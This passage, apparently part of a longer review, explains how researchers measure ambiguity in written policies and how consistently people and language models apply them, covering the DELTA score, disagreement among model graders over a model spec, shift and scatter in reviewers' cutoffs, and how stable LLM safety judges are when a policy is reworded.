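Dong and colleagues turn those decisions into a score they call DELTA. They use "ambiguity" for any kind of unclear wording. Each reader gets a policy and a case, then answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The judgment is 1 if the reader says the policy permits the case and does not prohibit it, 0 if the reader says the reverse, and 0.5 if the reader answers yes to both or no to both. Many readers answer no to both when a policy hardly bears on the case.

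Let *p* be the average judgment. The score for that case is

4*p*(1 − *p*).

If 70% of readers say that the policy permits the case and the rest say that it prohibits it, the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. This is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 42% here, where *p* is the share of readers who say the policy permits the case. Dong and colleagues double the chance because it can't exceed one half and they want a scale from 0 to 1. For the borderline ibuprofen reply, which 13 of 20 ordinary readers called a violation, the score would be 0.91. A policy's overall score is the average over all the cases in the test.

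The score has two parts. One comes from doubt within individual readers and the other from conflict between them. If *x* is one reader's judgment,

4*p*(1 − *p*) = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 × variance of *x*.

Two groups of ten readers can reach 0.84 in very different ways:

| Judgments of ten readers | Doubt within readers | Conflict between readers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1, three at 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
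| Four at 1, six at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

In the first group, all the readers are confident, but they disagree. In the second, no reader thinks the policy clearly prohibits the case, but most can't say it clearly permits it either. This difference gives some indication of which kind of unclear wording is responsible. A sentence with two meanings will often divide confident readers, while a gap in the policy tends to leave each reader undecided. Vague wording can have either effect. A policy that is general but clear scores close to zero, as it should.

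The result also depends on which cases are tested. If one case scores 0.84 and nine easy ones score zero, the policy averages 0.084, but testing only borderline cases would make the same policy look much worse. Dong and colleagues therefore compare policies only on the same cases with the same readers.

Collecting human judgments is slow, so another version uses language models to write the cases and stand in for the readers. One model invents people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and describes their concerns. A cheaper model then judges each case from each person's point of view.

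To check this version, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a statement that the university "values courage" to a ban modeled on the legal test for incitement. They paired these with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 means both put the policies in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This is a moderate match in a single domain, and it is uncertain because there were only 20 policies. A standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.76 for the correlation.

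Asking a model to rate a text's vagueness from 1 to 7 worked worse, and the ratings were only weakly associated with the human scores. A second prompt that told the model to imagine scenarios and consider how people might disagree about them also did poorly. A measure based on how concrete each word is showed little relationship to the human scores. Word-based methods have other problems too. Choi (2024) found in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* that estimates of how similar words are vary substantially with the collection of texts used to calculate them.

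Direct ratings probably respond to how a policy sounds. "The assistant must not be reckless with people's health" sounds vague, yet nearly everyone would agree that it rules out recommending an adult dose for a toddler. "The assistant must not recommend treatment that is not medically necessary" sounds precise but would divide readers over cosmetic surgery. Dong and colleagues built an artificial test from pairs like this, modeled on the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. Ten policies sounded vague but produced agreement, and ten sounded concrete but produced conflict. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, so it shows that direct ratings can fail badly but not how often.

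A more specific question may work better. Dong and colleagues describe a study by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal in which a language model scored prediction-market contracts on a checklist for clarity. The scores would distinguish a contract that later ended in dispute from one that did not about 75% of the time. However, someone has to write a new checklist for each field.

Lawyers have a more basic objection to this way of measuring unclear wording, which is that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, as the legal writer Bryan Garner maintains in *Ambiguity in Law*. The usual legal test is whether a text has more than one reasonable reading, but some readers are careless or want a particular result, and DELTA counts their answers like any others. This is a serious defect for a court deciding what a statute means. It matters less to a company that wants to know whether its reviewers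 will decide alike, because a careless reading still produces a different decision.

Researchers also used the score to test a common political defense of ambiguous wording, that it helps people who disagree on details unite behind a text. In four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support across opposing groups. In a British experiment, as ambiguity rose, strong agreement became less common, mild agreement and neutral answers became more common, and opposition hardly changed. However, all of the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers. The consultations also involved ordinary participants, so the defense may still hold for professional negotiators who need a deal.

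### When several models read the same text

Language models also disagree about whether replies comply with real policies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's then-current Model Spec and had them grade 5,000 replies from OpenAI's chatbots as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet graded 48.1% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of replies.

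Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The graders flagged about 40% of replies on average, so two graders flagging at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The graders' observed agreement averaged about 72%, which gives (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.42. They therefore achieved about 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance, a level researchers conventionally call moderate.

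Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest grader, but its strictness explains less than half of its disagreement with o3. The two disagreed on 32.5% of the replies. If they had ranked the replies identically and differed only in their cutoffs, they would have disagreed on 12.6%, the difference between their flag rates. It follows that about 10% of all replies were flagged by o3 but not by Claude.

Two cases show why the models disagreed. In one, a user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it deliberately left out established theories. In the other, a user asked the chatbot to put a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis, and it refused. Gemini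 accepted the refusal under a principle that lets the assistant push back on requests that harm the user's interests, while Claude rejected it under an exception for transforming text that the user supplies.

The curriculum case is one of ordinary vagueness, because it depends on how much "factual accuracy" covers. In the Holocaust case, the graders relied on different clauses, and the difficulty was deciding which should take priority. The researchers generated every scenario to force a difficult choice between two values, so agreement would presumably be higher on everyday replies.

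Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied this problem of combining clauses. Their "constitutions" are lists of 30 principles that a language model infers from people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. One principle, for example, favors the reply that uses bullet points. The task is to predict which reply people preferred rather than to find violations, but both require applying a written text.

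Researchers applied each list of principles in several ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked a reply. In another, the model cast a separate vote for each principle, and the majority decided. These two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The lists have no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, so the result depends on how they are applied.

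Clifford and colleagues compared different models, which the 73% figure does not, by having six models apply the same individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favored 72.2% of the time. A single model, run again on the same material, agreed with its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time. The disagreement rate was therefore 27.8% between models and 19.5% within one model, so about 70% of the disagreement between models would occur without changing models. Clifford and colleagues emphasize the remainder, which they attribute to real differences in how models interpret the principles.

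Much as in DELTA, repeated runs measure a model's uncertainty, and comparisons between models measure conflict. These measurements don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the text, since a model may change its vote because the principle is unclear or because its output is partly random. Rewriting the principles raised agreement between the two methods from 73% to 78%, so the text caused some of their disagreement. Agreement between models barely changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and the models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied at all. The rewritten principles were less ambiguous but also more complicated, which may have offset some of the benefit.

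Some evidence in the Model Spec study suggests that the problem lies in the policy's wording. When OpenAI's five models gave very different replies to a scenario, the majority of graders flagged all five replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the replies were similar. If five different approaches all break the policy, it may contain requirements that no single reply can satisfy at once. But the flags come from the same grader models whose readings of the policy are in dispute, so this evidence is not independent of those models.

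Neither study had a panel of people judge the same cases, though doing so would help to show whether the wording or the interpreter caused the disagreement. If people split over the homeschool curriculum as the models did, the wording is probably at fault. If nearly everyone gave the same answer, the company should check its interpreter before rewriting its policy.

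## How vague wording changes error rates

Vague wording can affect decisions in two ways. One is a shift, in which everyone reads the policy more leniently, or more strictly, than its author intended. Suppose every reader of "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice" takes "harmful" to mean "likely to cause lasting injury". They all pass a reply whose advice would cause a week of stomach pain, although the author wanted to stop such replies. The miss rate rises, but the false-alarm rate falls, because the same readers also pass harmless replies that sound risky. Balagopalan and colleagues found a shift toward leniency when people judged violations rather than facts.

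If half of the readers take "harmful" to mean lasting injury and the other half take it to mean any risk at all, the lenient half misses violations and the strict half raises false alarms. The group as a whole then makes more of both errors, a pattern called scatter.

### A model of shift and scatter

A simple model, of a kind psychologists use to study detection, can quantify the difference. Each reply gives its reader some evidence of a violation. The amount of evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for violating replies or −1 for permitted ones. A reader flags a reply if the evidence reaches that reader's cutoff. The two distributions overlap, so every cutoff produces some errors.

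Let the readers' cutoffs also follow a normal distribution, with average *c* and standard deviation *s*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then

miss rate = Φ((*c* − 1) / √(1 + *s*²)),

false-alarm rate = Φ((−1 − *c*) / √(1 + *s*²)).

A reader misses a violation when the evidence minus the cutoff is negative. This difference averages 1 − *c* for violating replies, and its variance is 1 + *s*² because the variances of independent quantities add up. Applied to the 10,000 replies in the running example, the formulas give:

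| Readers' cutoffs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Violations missed | Permitted replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 32 | 1,555 | 9.8% |
| All at +0.5 (lenient shift) | 30.9% | 6.7% | 62 | 655 | 17.4% |
| All at −0.5 (strict shift) | 6.7% | 30.9% | 13 | 3,024 | 5.8% |
| Spread of 1 around 0 (scatter) | 24.0% | 24.0% | 48 | 2,350 | 6.1% |

The lenient shift nearly doubles the misses, but it cuts total wrong decisions from about 1,590 to about 720 because permitted replies are so common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Scatter increases both kinds of error, adding 16 misses and 795 false alarms.

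Scatter in readers' cutoffs raises both error rates only if the average cutoff lies between −1 and +1. Above +1, readers already miss more than half of the violations, and scatter leads to a few more catches because some readers' cutoffs happen to be lower.

The model assumes that all readers see the same evidence, that one randomly chosen reader decides each reply, and that a reader's cutoff does not depend on the case. The last assumption is doubtful, since a reader could easily be strict about children's doses and relaxed about diets. The distance between the two averages is also arbitrary. Careless reading can also produce the same error rates as scatter in the cutoffs. If every reader used a cutoff of 0 but misjudged the evidence by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the error rates would again be 24.0%.

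Shift and scatter need different remedies because majority voting reduces the errors caused by scatter but not those caused by shift. If three readers with scattered cutoffs judge each reply and the majority decides, both error rates fall from 24.0% to 20.3%, and with a very large panel they approach 15.9%. If all the readers have a cutoff of +0.5, they miss 30.9% of violations no matter how many of them vote.

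A company with reference labels can tell the two apart from the error rates. Let *z* be the inverse of Φ, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

separation = *z*(1 − *m*) − *z*(*f*),

lean = −[*z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2.

Separation measures how well the readers tell violations from permitted replies, and a positive lean means their cutoff is more lenient than the midpoint between the two groups. Readers who share a cutoff of 0 have a separation of 2 and a lean of 0. The lenient shift raises the lean to 0.5 and leaves separation at 2, while scatter lowers separation to 1.41 and leaves the lean at 0. The interpreter in the running example, with 10% misses and 5% false alarms, has a separation of 2.93 and a lean of 0.18.

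### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Readers can also differ over a rule that contains no vague word, even a speed limit, which looks easy to automate because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

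The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and worked in three groups with different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received an additional written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy. Students in the letter-of-the-law group in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The instructions therefore seem to have affected how many tickets the programs issued. But the range from none to one ticket per reading covers all the programs, so it reflects both the effect of the instructions and any variation among students who had the same ones.

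Much of the variation came from choices the law does not specify. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver exceeds the limit three times, for 20, 40 and 60 seconds, by at most 2, 4 and 12 miles per hour. A program that treats every reading as an offense issues 120 tickets. One that treats each continuous stretch as an offense issues three. If it also tolerates 5 miles per hour over the limit, it issues one, and if it tolerates 15, it issues none.

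A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide whether 60 consecutive readings are one offense or 60. Automation made this a practical question, so it is a gap in the law rather than vagueness, as the previous section uses those terms. The medical-advice policy has the same gap. If a chatbot recommends the same adult dose for a toddler in five replies, the company could count one violation or five, and the base rate depends on that choice.

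The tolerance is a different kind of choice. Police officers usually ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, a lenient shift that most drivers know about and expect. Some tolerance was also practical in the experiment, because the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit. Automated systems often have such a margin. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, mention that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, also identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how technology enforces it.

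Hartzog and colleagues object that a program's designers must make every decision about context in advance, whereas an officer can make an exception at the roadside. The programmers seem to have seen the problem too. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked, all but one said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself. The researchers concluded that someone with actual authority to make rules should decide the small details of the code, and they warned against leaving them to outside contractors.

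The experiment measured how much the programs varied, but it couldn't measure their error rates because nobody had established the correct number of tickets for the drive. A program that issued 120 tickets was not necessarily less accurate than one that issued three. The programmers also had no legal training, and lawyers might have made more similar choices.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between readers is much easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no reference labels, but it cannot reveal a shift in the cutoff they all share. In the model, readers who share a cutoff of +0.5 agree on every reply but miss 31% of violations. If their cutoffs are scattered around 0 instead, two readers agree on only 74.7% of replies but miss fewer violations.

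A company can increase agreement among readers by adopting a worse policy. Suppose it replaces "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice" with "The assistant must not name any medicine". Readers would agree almost perfectly. But if 120 of the 200 harmful replies and 2,000 of the 9,800 harmless ones name a medicine, readers who applied the new rule without error would miss 40% of the harmful replies, including one that tells a user to treat chest pain with breathing exercises. They would also flag 2,000 harmless replies, so their precision would be under 6%.

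Low agreement guarantees errors, because when two readers disagree about a case with one correct answer, one of them is wrong. The average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which pairs of readers disagree, but agreement sets no upper limit on it. The scattered readers in the model disagree on 25.3% of replies, so their average error rate must be at least 12.7%. Their actual average is 24.0%.

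Kappa has the same limitation, and it also depends on the mix of cases. The scattered readers would have a kappa of about 0.33 on the 10,000 replies but 0.49 on a test set where half the replies are violations. A higher kappa in one study than in another may therefore reflect only the choice of cases. Comparing groups that judged the same material is safer.

### What detailed guidelines change

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group was also asked whether each post met the criteria, but had only a short definition.

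| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. The posts its readers disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the personal-view group disagreed about, which suggests that its readers mostly fell back on their own views. A one-sentence policy such as the medical-advice rule could easily have the same problem, with readers applying their own idea of harm while seeming to apply the rule.

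These results show that the guidelines greatly reduced scatter, but they are weaker evidence of shift. Agreement and kappa together imply how often each group gave the less common of the two answers. If *q* is that share, agreement by chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and solving for *q* gives about 20% for the personal-view and short-definition groups and 17% for the guidelines group. If the less common answer was the same in all three groups, the guidelines barely changed how many posts people flagged overall, though they could still have changed which ones.

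Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown. If each post had a correct answer, 72.5% agreement means that people with the short definition mislabeled at least 13.8% of the posts on average. With the guidelines, the minimum is 3.1%. The true error rate could be much higher, because if the guidelines wrongly exempted some kind of hateful post, all 20 people could follow them and label it as not hateful.

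Besides writing long guidelines, a company can reduce scatter by splitting the decision into smaller questions. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, tried this with reader comments from Maltese news sites. One group of 12 people decided whether each of 15 comments was hate speech under the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. A second group of 12 instead said whether the comment expressed a positive, negative or neutral attitude, whether a negative attitude targeted an individual or a group, and how the writer expressed it, for example through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

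Agreement on the final yes or no was 76.8% with the legal definition and 84.6% with the smaller questions. The researchers report values of 0.54 and 0.69 for Fleiss's kappa, the version that Röttger and colleagues used. They report 0.48 and 0.58 for Randolph's kappa, which assumes the same chance agreement for every set of cases. They probably swapped the two names, because with two possible answers Randolph's kappa is twice the agreement minus one, which rounds to 0.54 and 0.69 here. Fleiss's kappa would then have risen from 0.48 to 0.58. Either way, the evidence is weak because it rests on 15 comments that the researchers chose to cover five categories, including comments they already considered ambiguous.

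People agreed fairly well on a comment's attitude and target but much less on how the writer expressed the attitude. Some felt tempted to call a comment negative because they disagreed with it. Splitting the judgment into smaller questions does not help when the comment itself is ambiguous. One commenter asked the authorities to let a Nigerian woman in Malta "unite with her daughter in Nigeria", which could be a plea to bring the daughter to Malta or a call to deport the mother.

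Under this scheme, the researchers' formula replaces each reader's private cutoff for hate speech. This removes one source of variation between readers, but a mistake in the formula would shift every decision. For example, a comment that insults migrants without suggesting or threatening anything does not count as hate speech, even if all 12 readers recognize the insult. That may be right under Maltese law but wrong under a newspaper's own rules. Assimakopoulos and colleagues measured only agreement, and they say they have not yet tested whether the scheme helps people or classifiers detect hate speech more reliably.

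### Keeping similar criteria apart

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, do measure error rates. They tested whether a language model can apply one criterion at a time when a text might be objectionable for several reasons. They used three criteria:

- Appearance covers prominent offensive language, but not a single mild, joking or quoted word.
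- Intention covers text whose author favors harm, but not text that reports or criticizes it.
- Demonstration covers text that itself contains usable methods or details, but not a request for them.

In medicine too, a reply can break one such criterion without breaking the other. A reply that praises drinking bleach as a cure but gives no instructions would break only the intention criterion, while one that condemns the practice but includes a full recipe would break only the demonstration criterion.

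Four models judged texts from four public test sets under each criterion separately. These are the results for a sample of 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments:

| Model | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: miss rate | Intention: accuracy | Intention: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 6% | 91% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 9% | 92% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 8% | 89% | 38% |
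| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 17% | 75% | 48% |

Under the appearance criterion, the models missed few violations but raised many false alarms, often over mild, joking or quoted words. Under the intention criterion, every model had a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. Few comments violated that criterion, so even a model that missed most violations could score over 90% for accuracy. The same model, judging the same comments, therefore erred toward strictness under the appearance criterion and toward leniency under the intention criterion. Making it stricter under both would reduce the misses under intention but add to the false alarms under appearance.

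Whether the false-alarm rate or the miss rate was higher also depended on the material. On ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to a chatbot, three of the four models had a higher false-alarm rate than miss rate under the intention criterion, while Gemini still missed most violations. A company whose model over-flags or under-flags public comments therefore can't assume it will do the same with chatbot conversations.

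Zhang and colleagues also looked at texts for which two criteria called for different answers and counted how often a model got both right. A model that ignored the criteria and judged only the text would score zero, and coin flips would score 25%. On ToxicChat, with intention and demonstration as the two criteria, Llama scored 6%, Gemini 7%, Qwen 15% and GPT-5.2 17%. Scores for this pair ranged from 22% to 53% on the other three test sets. Under both criteria, Llama flagged a question about how to kill someone and get away with it, although the question contained no method. It also judged that a question about which piracy websites to avoid demonstrated how to do something harmful.

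A good score on this test can also be misleading. On Civil Comments, Gemini got both answers right for 72% of the texts where the appearance and intention criteria called for different answers, but for only 39% of the texts where they called for the same answer. A model that tends to flag comments under appearance and pass them under intention would produce this pattern without understanding the difference between the criteria.

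These error rates depend on the accuracy of the reference labels, which came mostly from another model. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and step-by-step methods, without seeing the criteria. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text was labeled as breaking the appearance criterion if its score for offensive wording was above 2. A lower cutoff would have turned some of the models' false alarms into correct decisions, so their apparent strictness depends partly on the cutoff. The researchers report that their main results held when they varied these cutoffs.

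Five people with research experience in language technology checked a sample of 200 texts, which included extra texts for which the criteria called for different answers. The majority agreed with the labels on 82% of texts under the appearance criterion, 84% under intention and 98% under demonstration. Wrong labels could therefore account for some of GPT-5.2's 37% error rate under the appearance criterion, but probably not most of it.

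The human check also helps separate unclear wording from poor interpretation. Pairs of people agreed on 70% of texts for appearance and 71% for intention, so some of the models' errors under those criteria may come from wording that people also find difficult. They agreed on 83% for demonstration, so when Llama treats a violent question as a set of instructions, the model is a likelier cause than the wording, although Zhang and colleagues think that clearer and more instructional prompts might help.

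## Whether the same policy in other words gets the same decision

If the company replaces "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice" with "Harmful medical advice from the assistant is prohibited", the policy still forbids the same replies, so the interpreter should make the same decisions. If the company instead replaces "harmful" with "life-threatening", some replies stop being violations, and the interpreter should allow them. A good interpreter's decisions should therefore stay the same under a meaning-preserving rewrite, which changes the policy's wording or order but not what it forbids, and should change in the right direction when the meaning changes.

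An interpreter can give the same decision for every rewording of a policy by ignoring the policy. A program that flags every reply containing the word "milligrams" does this, but its decisions also stay the same when the policy's meaning changes. PolicyShiftGuard's pairs of opposing policies would catch that program, but not an interpreter that follows changes in meaning and also changes its decisions when only the wording differs.

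### Separating rewording from chance

A flip is a change of decision on the same case when only the policy text or the run has changed. A language model can give different answers to identical input, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used this setting to ask models 500 legal questions, each 20 times in identical words. The questions came from US appeals cases that had divided the judges, and the models often did not give the same answer every time.

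A test of rewording therefore has to subtract the flips that would have happened anyway. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, do this with the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate after a rewrite − flip rate between identical runs.

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed about 7.9% of its decisions when the policy was reworded and 6.8% between identical runs, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points. If the medical-advice interpreter behaved this way, rewording the policy would appear to change 790 of its 10,000 decisions, but about 680 would have changed without rewording. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed about 8.5% of its decisions after rewording and 5.0% between identical runs. The difference is about 3.5 points, so rewording affected it about three times as much.

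The measure has a blind spot. Suppose an interpreter flags a reply with probability *p* under the original policy and *q* under the rewrite, and the runs are independent. Then

excess flip rate for that reply = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

If *p* is 20% and *q* is 40%, the excess is 12 points. If *p* is 50%, the excess is always zero, even if the rewrite makes the interpreter flag the reply every time, because a decision that is equally likely to be yes or no disagrees with any other decision half the time. The excess is negative if the rewrite makes the interpreter even more likely to give its usual decision, as when *p* is 20% and *q* is zero. Positive and negative excesses can cancel in the average.

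A company can avoid this by also rerunning the rewritten policy and subtracting the average of the two rerun rates. The result for each reply is (*q* − *p*)², which is zero only if the rewrite made no difference. Weng and colleagues ran each rewrite once per case, so their figures may understate the effect on cases where a model was least sure.

### Three rewrites that should change nothing

Weng and colleagues tested models that check whether an AI agent behaved safely. Each case was a record of an agent's inputs and actions, and the policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with fraud or sharing user data beyond what the user had authorized. The cases came from two public test sets, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other models judged subsets.

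Three kinds of rewrite were supposed to preserve the policy's meaning. The first changed the sentence structure, such as from active to passive. The second replaced words with synonyms, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from". The third moved exceptions to the front, so that "must not share private information without verified authorization" became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorization, followed by the ban.

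A language model wrote the rewrites, and three people compared them with the originals on six points, including the exceptions, the severity needed for a violation, and what to decide when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers replaced the rest until every rewrite passed.

This check is stricter than most, but it may still miss some changes in meaning. One of the researchers' examples of a synonym rewrite replaces "authorization" with "consent". A hospital may have legal authorization to share a patient's record without the patient's consent, so the two versions could require different decisions. Synonym rewrites caused the fewest excess flips in every model, though, so loose synonyms do not explain the main results.

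The first column below gives flips between identical runs. The next four give excess flips, and the last gives all flips when the researchers replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one.

| Model | Identical runs | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
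| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Claude and DeepSeek were most sensitive to moving exceptions to the front, and Gemini to changes in sentence structure. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the study, showed no excess flips. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate of 1.1% is also too small to distinguish from zero.

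In one case, an agent had copied public-health material into a blog post, which human annotators labeled safe. DeepSeek also classified it as safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again after the policy's sentence structure was changed. Under the synonym and exceptions-first versions, it classified the same post as unsafe. Its stated reason was that the agent had not verified its right to republish copyrighted text. Weng and colleagues suggest that wording about authorization led DeepSeek to look for missing authorization.

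A flip does not show which decision was wrong. In another of their examples, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a model classified the refusal as unsafe in every run under the original policy. Moving the exception to the front corrected the error by changing the model's answer to safe. Like agreement between readers, the excess flip rate uses no reference labels, so a company cannot use it to decide which version of its policy to keep.

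### How far the results carry over

The researchers repeated parts of the test, with quite different results for some models. These are the excess flip rates for the three meaning-preserving rewrites together:

| Model | First policy | First policy, run again later | Other cases (ATBench) | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 1.9% | −0.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
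| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four models under the first policy but the least stable under the second, which followed ASSEBench's own risk categories. The largest excess in the study, 10.4%, came from changing sentence structure with Gemini, but it fell to 2.1% when the researchers reran the first policy. They warn that providers may have updated the models between runs. A company therefore has to test an interpreter on its own policy, and again after an update.

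DeepSeek's trouble with exceptions is the most consistent finding. Moving exceptions to the front produced an excess of 9.5% in the later run, 4.1% on the new cases and 7.2% under the second policy, each time more than either of the other two meaning-preserving rewrites. Exceptions also caused trouble on SafePyramid, where gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given each rule already combined with its context. Both results suggest that models have difficulty connecting an exception with the rule it limits.

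The models rarely flipped on the same cases. For any two models, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. If the rewrites had changed the policy's meaning, the models would presumably have flipped on many of the same cases, so this is some evidence that the models are at fault. Because the overlap is so small, a majority vote among different models could also remove many of these flips.

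These rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. Half the cases in the researchers' ASSEBench sample are ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark, and most of a chatbot's replies have nothing to do with medicine. Even so, an excess of 1% would be 100 of the 10,000 medical-advice replies, half the number of violations.

### Telling a rewording from a change

After subtracting flips between identical runs, switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed 3 to 20 times as many decisions in the four smaller models as the worst meaning-preserving rewrite did. In GPT-5.6-sol, the switch raised the flip rate by about 53 points, and the worst rewrite did not raise it. For large changes, these figures do not support the conclusion Weng and colleagues draw, that the models react with "comparable strength" to meaningful and meaningless changes and cannot tell them apart.

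Of the 516 flips across the five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy. Excess flips from rewording are a defect, but the models' decisions clearly depend on the policy's content, since 32 to 71% of them change when the policy becomes more lenient and only a few percent change when it is reworded.

The claim is better supported for small changes in meaning. The researchers also tried two rewrites meant to alter the policy slightly, either by replacing "must not" with "should avoid" or by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct. These caused excess flips of 4.9% and 6.8% in Claude, about the same as when only the position of an exception changed. DeepSeek's decisions changed less often with "should avoid" than between identical runs. But the human checkers found no change of meaning in 30% of these rewrites, and even a real change may leave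 the correct decision the same in most cases. A model could therefore respond correctly and still produce few flips.

The strict-to-lenient switch is also an easy test to pass. The strict policy instructed the model to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one to lean toward "safe", so a model could get the direction right from the tone alone. A program that labeled everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would score perfectly on direction.

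Some of the models may have reacted too strongly to the change in policy. ASSEBench has two human labels for each case, one from a strict protocol and one from a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels agree. When the policy switched from strict to lenient, the four smaller models changed their decisions on 30 to 68% of the clear cases. The labelers followed the test set's own protocols rather than these two policies, so the labels do not prove that the changes were wrong, but they suggest that people would have kept the same decision in many of these cases.

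Changing a single clause is a more demanding test, because only decisions on the cases that the clause governs should change. Suppose the medical policy forbids naming a dose "unless the dose is on the package leaflet", and 300 of the 10,000 replies repeat a leaflet dose. If the company deletes the exception, the interpreter should start flagging those 300 replies and leave the other 9,700 decisions alone. An interpreter that instead starts flagging 150 of them and 150 unrelated replies changes the same number of decisions in the same direction, but makes 300 errors. Distinguishing the two interpreters therefore requires a list of the affected replies, not just a count of changes in each direction.

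### Flips on clear cases

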